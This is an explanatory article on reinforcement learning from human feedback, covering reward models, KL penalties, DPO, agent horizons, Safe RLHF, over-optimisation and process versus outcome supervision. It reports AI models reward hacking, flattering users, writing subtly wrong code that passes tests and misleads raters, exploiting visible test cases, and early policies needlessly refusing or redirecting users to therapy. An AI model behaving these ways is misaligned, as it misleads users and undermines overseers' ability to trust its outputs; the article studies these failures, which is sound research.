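# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it achieves and what it guarantees over many steps

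## How preference training works, and what counts as a step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward derived from human judgements of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule for calculating the reward. Few people could specify a polite and useful answer in code, but most can read two answers and pick the better one, and RLHF turns these choices into a reward.

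OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and developers have since used the method for Claude, Llama and many other assistants. People giving feedback usually judge one response at a time. The trained model may then hold a fifty-turn conversation, or work as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a payment system over many steps with little human input. What the judgements imply for this longer behaviour depends on what people judged and what the training maximised.

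The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to a score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips. Others had already trained agents on scores given by people. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions one such system, TAMER, but treats the 2017 paper as the primary reference.

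### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for preference training of language models. Its model, InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text from the internet.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next output or action a probability. The fine-tuned model, as it stood before preference training, served as the reference policy.

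Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Two contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time.

From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r, as a prediction of how highly people would rate the response. They fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

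P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives A one point more than B. Then the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. With no gap it is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. (The 73% here has nothing to do with the contractors' rate of agreement. Two raters who each choose A with probability 0.73 would agree with each other only 61% of the time.)

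Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made probable. For each pair, training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If A scores 1 higher than B and the rater chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the rater chose B, it adds 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and no particular score marks where a response becomes acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. A comparison only ranks responses against each other, so the less bad one still wins when both are bad.

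### Optimising against the reward model

In the last stage, the policy generates responses to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them without human judgment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. But the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters compared. If training pushes the policy hard enough towards high scores, it may lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly on the training reward but that the designers would not want.

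Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard goal as follows:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. E denotes the average over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

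This goal has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side π_opt, the quantity to maximise for a given prompt equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

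For example, if the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 favors A by 2.7 to 1. It chooses A over B 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. At β = 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces B, even though about a quarter of the raters preferred it. How closely a policy mirrors the spread of human opinion therefore depends partly on β, which the developer chooses.

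Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). It then substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels because only the difference between the two responses' rewards matters. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons and reach the same target without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

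By 2026 preference training had become one of several stages of post-training, the work done on a model after its first long pass over web text. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about verifiable rewards, also separates preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, from verifiable rewards, which rely on something like a unit test or an exact match. Developers combine the two. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, developers used checkable problems for most of the reinforcement learning and added preference reward models in the final stage. Several newer models go through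 a further stage, in which developers train specialist models for separate domains and then distil them into one.

Preference tuning itself also relies less on human raters than it once did. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, often following criteria that people have written, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Lambert describes a general shift from human to synthetic data. He also notes that the companies with the most complex models no longer publish their full training process, so public knowledge of current practice comes largely from open recipes.

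### Step, response and trajectory

The formulas so far treat y as one object that a rater can judge. For an agent, developers have to decide what that object is. A step is a unit of behaviour that someone could judge on its own, such as a line of reasoning or a tool call. A response is everything the model outputs in one turn. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one conversation or task run, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H.

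Suppose an agent books a trip in ten tool calls. The user has a meeting in Lisbon at nine on Wednesday and wants to spend at most €900. In its first turn, the agent reads the calendar, searches for flights, reads the fare conditions and holds a cheap flight that lands on Tuesday at 23:40. It reports this, and the user agrees. In its second turn, the agent pays for the flight, searches for hotels, books one near the venue, orders a taxi, updates the calendar and sends the itinerary. The hotel's front desk closes at 22:00, before the flight lands, so the user will be locked out.

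Feedback on each intermediate step is called process supervision, and a network trained on such labels is a process reward model. A rater judging the fourth call, the hold on the flight, sees that call and everything before it. The rater gives it a good mark because the day is right, the price is low and a hold costs nothing. The agent has not yet chosen a hotel, so the rater has no reason to object to the landing time. The rater of the seventh call, the hotel booking, could catch the mistake by comparing the hotel desk's hours with the landing time in the fourth call. A rater who reads only the seventh call sees a reasonable hotel at a reasonable price.

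Things change a little when the rater judges whole responses. The first response, with its four calls and its report to the user, still looks good. The second contains the bad booking, but the rater has to spot it among six calls and a summary that seems to be in order, and remember the landing time from the turn before.

A rater who sees the full trajectory, and perhaps a complaint from the traveller, can easily tell that the trip failed. But the rater now gives a single verdict on ten calls. Either an earlier flight or a hotel with a night porter would have saved the trip, and the label "bad" does not show which call to change. Giving one label to a finished trajectory or a final answer is called outcome supervision. Many automatic checks also work this way. For example, a program can check whether the total came to less than €900, then reward or penalise the entire run.

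*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that comparisons at a single state can be easier to collect than comparisons of whole trajectories, as with one frame of a video game instead of a full video, and that they give a richer training signal. Its method also accepts comparisons of whole trajectories, by multiplying together the probabilities that the policy gives to each action along the way. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, however, training on single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons than training on clips to reach the same results. Raters took a while to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Reading a log of tool calls is different from watching simulated robots, but a judge plausibly needs time to understand the context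 there too.

### How far ahead the training counts

What the training maximises is a separate choice from the level at which people give feedback. The training can favour the action with the highest reward at each step, or the actions that lead to the highest expected total reward over the trajectory, E[r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H)], where s_t is the state at step t (for the trip agent, everything that has happened so far) and a_t is the action it takes there.

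Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and collects one reward, and then the episode ends. Although each token (a word or part of a word) could be counted as an action, the whole response behaves as a single action because the reward model scores the finished text and, as Lambert explains, implementations usually apply no discount to later tokens. He says the horizon in RLHF for language models is often 1, though developers can use a longer one to model conversations of several turns. The next prompt usually comes from a dataset, so the model's response doesn't affect it.

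The 2017 experiments paired short feedback with a long horizon. People judged clips of a second or two, but the agents maximised the sum of predicted rewards over long stretches of play. Single-response training came to look like the natural form of the method only later, with the move to chatbots.

For the trip agent, this difference could decide which flight it books. Suppose that raters of single steps give the late flight 0.8 and a more expensive afternoon flight 0.6, and that the remaining calls would earn 3 points after the late flight, because some of them go wrong, and 5 after the afternoon flight. With the same raters and scores, training on the current step alone favours the late flight, 0.8 to 0.6, while training on the total favours the afternoon flight, 5.6 to 3.8. Including later scores helps only if those scores are sound. If the raters of the hotel booking never check the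 desk's hours, the locked door doesn't lower any score, and both methods favour the late flight.

Labels for process reward models commonly record whether a step is correct, but Lambert points out that a correct step need not mean the model is on the right path. The hold on the late flight, for example, was a correct step on a bad path. A developer can instead run the agent many times from the state after a given call, record how often the trip works out, and use that frequency as the label for the call. Maximising this score one step at a time takes the future into account, because the label estimates how the trip will turn out. However, the estimate is for the policy that made the runs, and training changes the policy.

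### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A claim that a training method guarantees good behaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

A theorem can guarantee near-optimal average reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, call a policy ε-optimal if its expected total reward over the H steps is within ε of the best achievable. They prove that an algorithm can find such a policy with high probability from comparisons of either single state-action pairs or whole trajectories. The proof assumes that the raters' choices follow a known formula, such as Bradley-Terry, and that the true reward is among the functions the algorithm considers. Wang and colleagues show that the first assumption is hard to drop, because if the formula is unknown, the comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. They show that the same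 can happen if raters always pick the better trajectory, since their choices then reveal which trajectory is better but not by how much, and calculating average reward requires the amounts. Proofs for fixed datasets add a condition on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that the trained policy will reach.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only an average. If each of the ten calls earns up to 1 point, a perfect trip earns 10. An agent that books 99 perfect trips and earns nothing on the hundredth averages 9.9, so it counts as 0.1-optimal no matter what happened on that hundredth trip.

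Training can also produce good measured behaviour on inputs like those in training, which is what Ouyang and colleagues tested. They split their data by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts the model had never trained on, and asked contractors which responses they preferred. Such a test requires no assumption about how raters choose, and it is the most direct evidence available that the training worked. It gives a rate, with a margin of error, that applies to similar prompts and to behaviour of similar length. If the trip agent succeeded in 990 of 1,000 test bookings, a travel company would have good reason to expect about 99% on similar bookings next month. It would have much less reason to expect that rate on a job of two hundred calls, or on an airline's website unlike any in the test.

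The strictest claim is that a bound holds on every trajectory, so that the agent never spends more than €900 in any run. Preference training with a KL penalty does not guarantee this. In the formula for its optimum, the factor exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward, so the optimal policy can still do anything the reference policy could do, if only rarely. Suppose the reference policy overspends with probability 1%, and the reward model scores overspending 5 points below the alternative. At β = 1 the optimal policy still overspends about once in 15,000 runs. A smaller β lowers that rate quickly, but only because the reward model scored overspending below the alternative. If the reward model had scored it higher, a smaller β would make overspending more likely.

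A company that needs the spending limit to hold every time can build it into the payment tool, which then refuses any charge that would take the total above €900, whatever the policy outputs. That works for conditions that a programmer can state in advance, such as a spending limit. Developers mostly leave other kinds of conditions to training, such as whether the hotel will let the traveller in at midnight.

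## Training experiments with judgements of single responses

Much of the evidence that RLHF improves assistants comes from experiments in which raters compare single responses, first to train the model and then to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such an experiment in 2022. Today's models are far more capable than the ones tested, but the two papers report in unusual detail who judged what, and researchers still analyse Anthropic's data.

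### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they recognised sensitive material. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three.

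Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, the gap narrowed, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

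The result didn't depend on the particular contractors. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But all these people came through the same two hiring platforms, so these results are weak evidence about the wider public's preferences.

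The gains in truthfulness are less clear. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues say in one place that InstructGPT's answers to these questions were truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's, and in another that the improvement was small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

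InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, its outputs were no less toxic than GPT-3's, and when instructed to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

This makes sense because Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. They say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models usually follow the user's instructions even when this could cause harm. The instructions to raters probably had smaller effects too. When asked about firing a cannonball into a pumpkin, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Its developers suspect that it hedged like this because they had told raters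 to reward humility.

### A comparison at every turn

In the Anthropic experiment, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected judgements during conversations. They asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any text-based task. At each turn the worker picked one of two possible responses, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness conversations, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the full dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

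The data come from dialogues of several turns, but each judgement covers only the next response. The reward model took the whole conversation so far as input and scored the response at its end. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded one response at a time, as OpenAI's had. If a response would have led the user into trouble three turns later, this counted against it only to the extent that the rater had foreseen the trouble.

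The reward models predicted the workers' choices slightly better at the first turn than at later ones, where their accuracy stayed nearly constant. This suggests that the models can handle a longer context, but their accuracy doesn't measure whether a series of preferred responses makes a good conversation.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers preferred the best model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues treat this result with caution because the writers' prompts were mostly easy and not very realistic. One worry at the time was that preference training would damage a model's other abilities, as it had with InstructGPT until OpenAI mixed ordinary text back into the training. Anthropic's small models got worse on standard tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters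 improved when tested without examples in the prompt.

The raters were a weak point, agreeing with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. They often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. The trained models also largely kept the biases of the language models they started from. They wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases closely followed those of the original models.

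### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. In helpfulness comparisons, people tend to prefer a full answer, while the safer response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, so a model trained on only one kind of data usually prefers the wrong response in the other.

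Training on both kinds of data solved most of this for reward models, especially large ones. Raising the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold lowered the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% and the largest model's by only 1.5%. The trained policies were harder to fix. Early versions recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on a dangerous request. Because red-teaming workers always picked the more harmful response, the data showed what to avoid but, after the first turn, never showed a skilful reply. They had hoped the model would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly achieved this by adding more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that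 others let workers choose the better response in both helpfulness and red-teaming conversations.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) proposed separating the two goals. Their raters ranked the same responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

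A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the safety rankings together with the labels, so that harmful responses should have a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below. Unlike an ordinary reward, the cost thus has a natural zero, and this lets Dai and colleagues write down a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

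This would be a bound on each response, at least as far as the cost model is right. But Dai and colleagues did not train on it, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee safety for every possible response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for relaxing the condition. The limit they used instead applies to the average:

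E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. Training subtracts λ times the left-hand side from the expected reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the test prompts, many of them dangerous requests. After three rounds of training, the model gave harmful responses to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca. In a separate test judged by GPT-4, none of seven fixed weights on the cost did as well as the weight that changed during training.

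### Why an average limit does not bound each response

Suppose every harmless response has a cost of −1, every harmful one has a cost of 4, and d is 0. If a share p of responses is harmful, the average cost is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1. The average therefore stays within the limit as long as at most one response in five is harmful.

Setting d to 1 would rule out harmful responses if every harmless one had a cost of −1, since 5p − 1 ≤ −1 only if p is zero. But a flat refusal may well score lower than a harmless answer, say −3. If the policy refuses half of all prompts, the average becomes 5p − 2, so needless refusals on innocent questions offset harmful answers elsewhere, and the stricter limit again allows one response in five to be harmful.

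A limit on the average cost can also limit how often harm occurs, provided costs have a minimum. If no response costs less than −m, adding m to every cost makes them all nonnegative. The average is then at most m − d, and each harmful response contributes more than m, so the harmful share can't exceed 1 − d/m. With m = 3 and d = 1, that bound is two thirds. With d = 0, nearly all responses could be harmful, as long as the cost of each is only slightly above zero. The 2.45% that Dai and colleagues measured is far below what their constraint guarantees, and we know it only because raters read the responses.

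Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They argue that with a moving λ, the theory guarantees the limit only on average over the rounds of training, whereas a developer releases one model. They also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, when a response told a novelist to call a locksmith, the cost model scored it as unsafe. The cost model passed only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, and it rejected more than 600 that human experts considered safe. The cost models had classified between 85% and 96% of responses correctly on Dai and colleagues' own test data, so much of the failure may come from the change of prompts.

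Pandit and colleagues also argue that the way the cost model learns is flawed. Ranking k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels, so as k grows, the rankings should outweigh the labels and push the costs of some safe responses above zero. This part of the critique is less convincing, because the loss function that Dai and colleagues give counts a response's label once for every pair that contains the response. When a safe response with a cost of exactly zero is paired with a safer one at or below zero, the ranking term pushes the first response's cost up with a slope of at most 0.5, and the label pushes it down with a slope of 0.5. Sensitivity to keywords needs some other explanation, such as the choice of training examples.

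Their alternative trains the cost model on labels alone and uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess below any chosen ε, though the required penalty grows as 1/ε. In practice they use a moderate value found by experiment. They say the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every response would make training focus on the single worst response and become brittle.

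The reported gains depend on who judged. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the new method gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, as judged by the same cost model that the new method had trained against. When people compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts, the new method won 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

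*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors by Chittepu and colleagues that change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. Both conditions are stronger, but they still apply to the distribution of responses, so a model that rarely gives a harmful response can satisfy them.

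### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Every method so far trains against a learned score, which tracks people's judgements only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured where that point lies. Asking people about every version of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models (the proxies) on comparisons labelled by the gold model, trained policies against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model.

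The policies improved at first and then got worse, while their proxy scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, here the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to 0 at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

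The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score that a policy would reach. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it over-optimised about as much and its score peaked at about the same distance.

They found that the KL penalty, which developers add to prevent this, raised the proxy score that a policy achieved at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. In this setup, a developer could have done about as well by stopping training earlier. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

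Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem with data from people rather than a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. When crowdworkers compared policies from different points in training, they also saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted.

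Bai and colleagues responded by collecting fresh data. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, then retrained. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, raters clearly preferred the policy that had learned from a mixture including newer comparisons. Gains get harder to find, though. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices in the oldest data but 67% in the newest, where both responses were usually good.

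According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise-and-fall curve in 2024 in methods that optimise the policy directly on comparisons, so leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem. The 2026 paper also notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect. Nobody has yet settled how far a policy can safely move given the comparisons available.

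### Sycophancy

Over-optimisation arises from errors in the reward model, while raters are assumed to be right. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, could arise even with a perfect reward model if raters reward agreement.

Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had released. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as whether a response matches the user's beliefs, and used a regression to estimate how each feature affects the rater's choice when the others stay the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

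*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the effect is smaller and more local. It re-examines three datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, though the differences were again small. It concludes that preference data can encourage agreement in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and how raters worked, but do not consistently teach flattery.

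A small effect in the data can still become a large one in the policy. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 53% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the flattering one 77% of the time. At β = 0.02, it gives the flattering one about 400 times as often as the other. Real training usually stops well before that optimum, and a reward model may not learn such a small preference. But the size of the preference in the data isn't enough to predict how sycophantic the trained model will be.

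Finished models agree with users too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a test across seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. The problem has therefore outlasted the early experiments, but the test does not show that preference training caused it, because such models go through several kinds of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training setup.

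Better reward models won't reduce sycophancy much if users like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in, although OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. A developer who wants less sycophancy has to change what raters reward, for instance by having them check the user's claim before comparing the responses.

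### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Bai and colleagues give an early example, in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. One response is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a confident explanation with subtle errors, including the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the explanation much higher. The researchers had written both responses themselves, so the text was unlike anything in the training data, but they concluded more generally that training no longer penalises errors properly once they become subtle enough.

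*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this worse. Wen and colleagues had people evaluate a model's answers from before and after the training, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After training, the model convinced people more often that it was right, although its accuracy hadn't improved. The additional approval therefore went to wrong answers, and the raters' judgements became less accurate.

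The programming task shows how this can happen. After RLHF, the model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage this. Earlier research had deliberately produced misleading models by using rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues argue that a method's success at detecting those models is a poor guide to whether it will detect models that become misleading unintentionally.

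InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3, and RLHF improved the TruthfulQA results of Anthropic's larger models, so we shouldn't conclude that RLHF generally makes models less truthful. The danger is greatest when checking an answer takes more time or skill than the rater has, which becomes more common as models are used for harder work.

Checkable rewards are a remedy only to the extent that the check is complete. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, had passed their tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on newer models that exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. They rightly add that these cases come from particular tasks and setups, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

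### What a win rate averages over

A win rate measures how often raters prefer a response, but doesn't measure how bad the losing responses are. An awkward poem and dangerous medical advice each count as one loss. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Bai and colleagues say they essentially studied average behaviour, and describe studying the worst case as a clear next step. They suggest that a reward that penalises bad responses more heavily might help with this.

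The average also depends on the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took their prompts from customers, while Dai and colleagues deliberately included many dangerous ones, so the 85% and 2.45% figures come from quite different samples. Neither figure would necessarily hold for a new group of users, let alone for agent tasks.

The unit of judgement is still a single response, even in Anthropic's live conversations, where workers compared two models turn by turn. If a student wants help with ten algebra problems, a full solution may be preferred to a hint at every turn, and the student still can't solve an eleventh problem alone.

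## Training experiments with judgements of single reasoning steps

A rater who judges a whole solution to an algebra problem can miss a bad step in the middle. Starting in 2022, researchers tested whether feedback on each step works better. They mostly used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and an expert can check the steps.

Suppose 16 of 64 pupils play an instrument, and a model has to give the percentage. It writes:

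1. The share is 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6 above and below leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%.

The answer is right, but the second step is wrong because cancelling digits isn't a valid operation. It would turn 12/24, which equals 1/2, into 1/4. A program that checks only the final answer accepts the solution, while a person who labels each step rejects the second step.

A network trained on the program's verdicts is called an outcome reward model. It predicts whether the whole solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step, usually with the probability that the step is correct. To compare solutions, developers combine each solution's step scores into one number by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If the three steps above score 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the product is 0.044 and the minimum is 0.05, so the solution ranks low either way.

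Scoring a solution by the product of its step scores can give a different ranking from scoring it by the minimum when solutions differ in length. Five steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, and fifteen steps scored 0.97 each have a product of 0.63, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product and the longer one by minimum. The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are.

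### Final answers and reasoning errors

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

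Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. The researchers labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

In the purest form of outcome training, the model started from five worked examples in its prompt and learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the purest form of process training, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

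| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
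| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome training nearly matched process training on final answers while using only a few tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But more of its correct answers were reached through bad reasoning. One solution reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, or 31.7% if one rater were enough.

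The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at judging reasoning steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

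The reinforcement learning on step scores treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, then learned to imitate the results. When the trained model wrote a single solution, its final answer was wrong 34.4% of the time, down from 41.1%. Training on whole solutions selected by the outcome reward model lowered this error rate to 31.2%. Selecting step by step therefore did no better than selecting whole solutions, although the process reward model had learned from far fewer examples.

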